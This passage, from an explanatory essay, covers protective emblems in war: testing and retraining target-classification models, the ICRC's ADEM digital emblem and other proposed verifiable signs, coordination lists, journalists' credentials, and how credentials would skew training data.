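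The test also needs enough scenes. If the model would fail on 1% of scenes, a test of 300 random ones has a 95% chance of including at least one failure, while a test of 50 has only a 39% chance. Paired scenes also miss proxies, because the ambulance travels in the same convoy in both versions. Engineers can look for such proxies by comparing the old and new models' scores for real ambulances, or by making pairs that differ in convoy movement.

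### Checks on every retraining

A *locked test set* is a collection of scenes that nobody may use for training and that nobody may change without recording the change. Engineers who repeatedly adjust a model until it passes a test may fit it to those scenes, so a separate team should hold the set and run the final test. The army will need new scenes as vehicles and sensors change. It should add them as a new version and keep running the old one, or it won't know whether a different result comes from the model or from the test.

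Each new model also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the army compares it only with the previous model and accepts any change in the weight on the cross of up to 0.1. Fourteen retrainings could each pass this test and together raise the weight from 0 to +1.4. The speeding ambulance would then score 0.71 and become a possible target. Testing every version against an unmarked copy of the scene, or against the first approved model, would reveal the change much earlier.

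When a model fails, the army can return to the last version that passed, if someone saved it. This is called *rollback*. It also removes anything useful the new model had learned, such as how to recognise rocket launchers hidden in vans. Devitt and colleagues recommend that suppliers deliver all the training data with the model, and that others be able to rebuild the model exactly from that data. Engineers could then retrain the model without a suspicious incident but keep the footage of the launchers. But if the bad footage arrived before the first approved model was trained, every saved version may contain the same error.

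## Can verified signs replace recognised ones?

Anyone can copy a red cross, so a different approach is to check who issued the sign. A hospital would have a *credential*, a statement from an authority that the other side can check and that an impostor can't produce by copying how it looks. The ICRC is developing such a sign for computer networks, which is at the prototype stage. Engineers in Germany have proposed one that drones and missiles could read, but it exists only on paper.

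### The Red Cross digital emblem

The ICRC's digital emblem would mark computers and data, such as a hospital's patient records, as off limits to cyber attacks. Like a painted cross, it would create no new legal protection, as Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* points out. *Conceive, standardize, integrate* (D'Cunha, 2024) reports that the ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations.

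ADEM relies on *digital signatures*. A signer has two linked keys, which are very long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign statements, and anyone can use the public key to check the signatures. If someone alters even one character of a signed statement, the check fails.

Suppose a hospital wants to mark the server that holds its patient records. Under the design that Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out, the process would go roughly like this:

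1. The hospital gives its public key to an authority, such as a government.
2. The authority signs an *endorsement*, which states that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The endorsement can limit which addresses the hospital may mark and how long each emblem may last.
3. The hospital signs the emblem itself, which lists the protected internet addresses and gives an expiry date. Linker's sample emblem lasts 31 days.
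4. The hospital publishes both statements in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn website names into numerical addresses.
5. A military hacker who is considering an attack looks up the entry. The hacker's software checks the signatures and dates, and whether the emblem stays within the limits of the endorsement.

Organisations must also record their main public keys in public logs linked to their websites. This prevents a ministry from showing different keys to different armies or later denying that it used a key.

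The check has more than two possible results. An emblem may be unsigned or invalid, or it may reach one of three levels.

| Level | What the checker has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Signed | The holder of a certain key issued the emblem |
| Organisational | That key belongs to a named organisation |
| Endorsed | Another organisation vouches for the issuer |

Each level also has a "trusted" and an "untrusted" version, depending on whether the checker already trusts a key involved. Soldiers would probably start by trusting the keys of their own state and its allies. But the hospitals they need to spare are often on the other side, and the enemy's government may be the only authority that has endorsed them. Several authorities can endorse the same hospital, so a neutral state or an aid organisation could vouch for it as well. A checker can verify mathematically who vouched for a hospital but not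 whether they were honest, and Linker offers no definite rule for choosing whom to trust.

### Checking without being noticed

An attacker won't check for a digital emblem if checking reveals the attack. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) warn in *Digital Emblems* that if a network's owner could detect these checks, they could post emblems to catch intruders by watching who reads them. D’Cunha and Vignati (2026) note in *IHL’s lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that observing a physical emblem, such as a painted cross, doesn't tell its bearer that someone is watching.

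With DNS, the hacker's query can look like any other visitor's. Whoever runs the directory server may still see it, so the hacker relies on many other people making lookups too. A lookup reveals little if it is one of 10,000 that day, but might reveal a lot if there are only three. Fainchtein and colleagues accept this kind of hiding if there are enough other lookups, and they require designers to state exactly who could detect a check.

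After an attack, investigators may be able to show that the emblem was available at the time, but because the check is undetectable, neither the hospital nor its government can find out whether the attacker read it. A prosecutor who wants to prove that the attackers knew what they were hitting would therefore need evidence from the attackers' own records.

### From prototype to standard

The ICRC presented the ADEM prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national Red Cross societies had already tested it, and the next phase of testing and refinement will take several years. Linker's *The digital emblem signaling legal protection in cyberspace* notes that the developers had also tried it with NATO in a 2025 military exercise. According to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire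 numérique* (2026), the new phase still has to answer the basic question of who could certify that an organisation is humanitarian.

Two bodies are working on technical standards: the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community that writes the internet's technical rules. The working group's charter, in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, calls for a list of requirements, an architecture and a protocol, strictly in that order. The group had planned to call for final comments on the requirements in November 2025, but Fainchtein and colleagues were still revising them in July 2026.

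States would then have to write the digital emblem into law, either by amending the annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. States have changed the technical rules before, adding a flashing blue light for medical aircraft in the 1970s because a cross on the fuselage is invisible at night. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told Swissinfo that writing the digital emblem into law would allow the existing rules on misuse to apply fully to it, including the duty of states to suppress misuse. The change would also settle much of the doubt about whether the ban on improper use covers digital signs.

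Even a finished standard wouldn't immediately help a drone identify a protected truck. The IETF group is starting with things that have an internet domain name, and its charter excludes QR codes, Bluetooth and the short-range radio used in payment cards. A drone that detects a truck has no way to determine which domain name, if any, belongs to it.

### A valid emblem on the wrong machine

A signature can prove that a hospital marked an internet address, but not that the machine using the address belongs to the hospital. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways for a dishonest network administrator to exploit this. The administrator could give a military computer the protected address, or route its traffic through a hospital computer so that the traffic seems to come from the hospital.

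Liskij and colleagues propose a stronger check that uses a secure area inside the processor of every protected device. This area adds a signed token whenever a program on the device opens an encrypted connection. To check a target, the attacker must first secretly install a small program on it. When the program connects to the attacker's server, the token shows whether the program is running on the same machine as the secure area. The device can't distinguish that server from an ordinary website, so the check stays hidden. In a prototype, creating a token took about 144 milliseconds per connection.

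The drawback is that an attacker has to break into a computer to find out whether it is off limits. D'Cunha and Vignati read the duty to respect medical units as a ban on interfering with their work, not only on attacking them, so lawyers could reasonably dispute whether breaking in to check is lawful. Liskij and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers have extracted secret keys from this kind of hardware. Anyone who extracted a key could copy the emblem onto other machines.

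A radio credential for ambulances would have a similar weakness. Smugglers could take the transmitter out of an ambulance and install it in a truck, or relay signals from a real ambulance nearby.

### A sign that weapons could read

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, start from the fact that the crew of a long-range weapon may be too far away to see a cross at the target. They propose an emblem that a weapon could detect by radio as well as with cameras for visible and infrared light. For a hospital, it could work as follows:

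1. The hospital transmits a distinctive radar signal.
2. The weapon detects the signal and uses its own GPS position to work out where the sender is.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected building is registered there.
4. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital.
5. If the tag replies, the weapon breaks off the attack and steers away.

Hinck and colleagues suggest that a human could decide unclear cases, such as when the weapon can't reach the database. They describe a design but report no trial of it. They estimate that some radar signals can travel about 100 kilometres, but that even a long-range tag works only up to about two kilometres. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers two kilometres in eight seconds, so it would have very little time for the last two steps. Storage is also limited, because a standard digital certificate takes up one to two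 kilobytes, while a simple tag without its own power supply holds about one.

Medics on foot can't carry a radar transmitter. For them, Hinck and colleagues suggest reversing the system by putting a tag on every portable weapon and treating anyone without a tag as protected. This would avoid endangering medics who have no credential. But a fighter could gain protection by removing the tag from their weapon, which is even easier than painting a cross, and every weapons manufacturer would have to take part.

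Researchers also disagree about who should be in charge. Hinck and colleagues favour a central, neutral authority such as the ICRC, which could revoke a misused emblem or even all of an offending side's emblems. The ICRC's own project rejects central control. D'Cunha and Vignati want each competent authority to decide when and where its medics display the emblem, without outside permission. Mass revocation might deter a government from misusing its emblems, but honest crews would also lose a convenient way to prove they are protected.

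Radio signs could also make misuse harder to document. A witness can photograph a red cross on an ammunition truck, but not a radio signal. Hinck and colleagues add that a drone may turn away from a marked target without its operators finding out. An enemy could also jam a hospital's signal, making it look as if the hospital never had one.

### Telling the other side in advance

Aid organisations already use a simpler form of verification. They give armies the coordinates of their buildings, or the route and timing of a convoy, so that soldiers can compare what they see with a list.

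The list works only if the right people read and believe it. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drone strikes killed seven workers from the food charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. The charity had coordinated the trip with the Israeli military, and its cars had logos on their roofs. According to the military's inquiry, the officers directing the drone did not know the details of the convoy's plan, and the drone's camera could not pick up the logos at night. The officers had also seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks and believed that Hamas had taken over the vehicles.

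A radio credential might have made up for the missing plan and the invisible logos, because the drone could have read it in the dark without anyone passing on a message. But it probably wouldn't have changed the officers' belief about Hamas, because someone who thinks gunmen have taken over an aid worker's car will expect the car's credential to be genuine. A call to the charity would have been more useful.

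An army that wants to hit hospitals can also use a register to find them. Hinck and colleagues add a 2021 strike in al-Atareb, Syria, to the earlier examples of strikes on hospitals that had reported their positions. These cases don't show that the attackers used the coordinates to choose their targets, but the risk is serious enough that Fainchtein and colleagues want digital emblems to be removable. They mean that nobody should be able to tell afterwards that a system ever had one, so letting an emblem expire is not enough.

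Gisel is more optimistic. He told Swissinfo that some people in 1864 might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more attacks, but "the opposite proved true". He gave no figures, and the medics in recent wars who removed their crosses evidently judged their risk differently. An organisation could reduce the danger by letting an army check one location at a time, but an army that checked enough locations could reconstruct the list.

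### Who could vouch for a journalist?

No treaty names a body that must approve the use of a PRESS vest. Journalists can get the Protocol's identity card from the government of their own country, the country where they live or the country where their news organisation is based. But a government at war may refuse a card to a critic or give one to a spy, and a reporter in exile may have no government willing to issue one.

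Fainchtein and colleagues list the press as a possible use for digital emblems but don't propose an issuer. Journalists' unions know the profession better than ministries do, but many freelancers and local reporters don't belong to one, and an army may regard a union as partisan. ADEM's endorsement system offers a partial solution, because a union, a foreign broadcaster and a neutral state could all vouch for the same reporter. To be impartial, they would have to judge whether someone does journalistic work, not whether they approve of it. Rejected applicants would need a way to appeal, and reporters who never applied would still be civilians.

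### Claimed professions in AI services

AI chatbots have a similar problem with claimed professions. Anyone can type "I am a nurse", so a model that gives nurses fuller answers about drug overdoses will also give them to people who lie. Some providers now verify professionals before giving them wider access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, relaxes some restrictions on cybersecurity work for security specialists who verify their identity. A verified specialist can still misuse the access, and a thief can take over the account. The system can also wrongly reject an honest nurse's unverified claim, but the nurse will usually only get a less useful answer.

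### When the credential is real and the use is not

If smugglers steal an ambulance with a working credential and load it with ammunition, every signature will still be valid. ADEM's rules allow issuers to mark only things used solely for protected purposes, but a signature can't show what the ambulance is carrying now.

An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If the credential lasts 31 days and is stolen on the second day, the thief may have four weeks unless someone notices and revokes it. If it lasts one day, the thief has a day at most, but a rural clinic that loses its internet connection for two days will also lose its proof. Theft of the private key is worse, because the thief can keep signing new emblems until the authority's endorsement expires or is revoked. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore require any system of authorisation to plan for stolen keys.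 Revocation helps only if the checker receives it, and a drone with a jammed radio may have an outdated revocation list.

### What verification does to the training data

Credentials would divide the marked vehicles in an archive into those with working credentials and those without. In the complete archive from the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 marked vehicles were hostile. Suppose eight of those ten were trucks with painted crosses and two were stolen ambulances with working credentials. The table shows what happens as more of the 990 honest crews obtain credentials.

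| Honest crews with a credential | Hostile share of vehicles with a credential | Hostile share of marked vehicles without one |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 900 | 0.2% | 8.2% |
| 980 | 0.2% | 44.4% |

The crews behave the same way in every row, and the same ten vehicles are hostile. With 600 credentials, a classifier would learn that a marked vehicle without one has about six times the odds of being hostile. With 900, a marked vehicle without a credential looks more dangerous than vehicles with no cross, 5% of which are hostile. In the last row, the ten honest crews still without a credential appear to have an almost even chance of being hostile, only because the other honest crews have signed up.

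Those ten crews would probably belong to small clinics and local charities, which can least afford proof. Stéphane Duguin, who runs a Geneva foundation that helps protect aid groups from cyber attacks, told Swissinfo that nobody yet knows what the digital emblem will cost, and that some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt it. Others may choose not to adopt it. Fainchtein and colleagues note that most medical charities use their own logos even when they could get permission to use the red cross. They add that customary law gives those charities the same protection, provided soldiers can reasonably understand what the logo means.

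The group with credentials has the opposite problem. A credential keeps out the painted trucks but doesn't stop real holders from abusing it, and soldiers who trust it may stop searching vehicles that carry one. If both stolen ambulances get through, the archive will contain no hostile vehicle with a credential, so the weight on the credential will keep falling and stealing an ambulance will become more worthwhile.

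Verification can also improve the records. If an army logged every credential its sensors read, it would have a count of ordinary ambulance trips, which most archives lack. Logging wouldn't alert the crews, because the log would stay with the checker. If an authority discovered that someone had stolen a credential in March, engineers could find every recording of it since then and review the labels. But a log of where ambulances go could also serve as a target list, so the army would need to restrict access to it and delete old entries.

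An army should keep the credential out of the threat score, as it does with the red cross, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat unsigned vehicles as hostile. Even a rule that only lowered the scores of vehicles with a credential would move the others up a ranked list of suspects. Engineers could check that the credential doesn't affect the score by using the paired tests from the previous section to compare the same scene with a valid credential, an expired one and none.

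The credential is more useful in the separate check made after soldiers or software notice a protective mark. If the credential is valid and nothing else looks wrong, soldiers could wave an ambulance through sooner, although they would still need to search some of these ambulances at random to catch stolen ones. If the credential is missing or fails, they should carry out the ordinary check. Liskij and colleagues point out that a failed check doesn't show that a device is unprotected, since someone may have tampered with the token or its transmission. The same applies to an ambulance with a broken transmitter.
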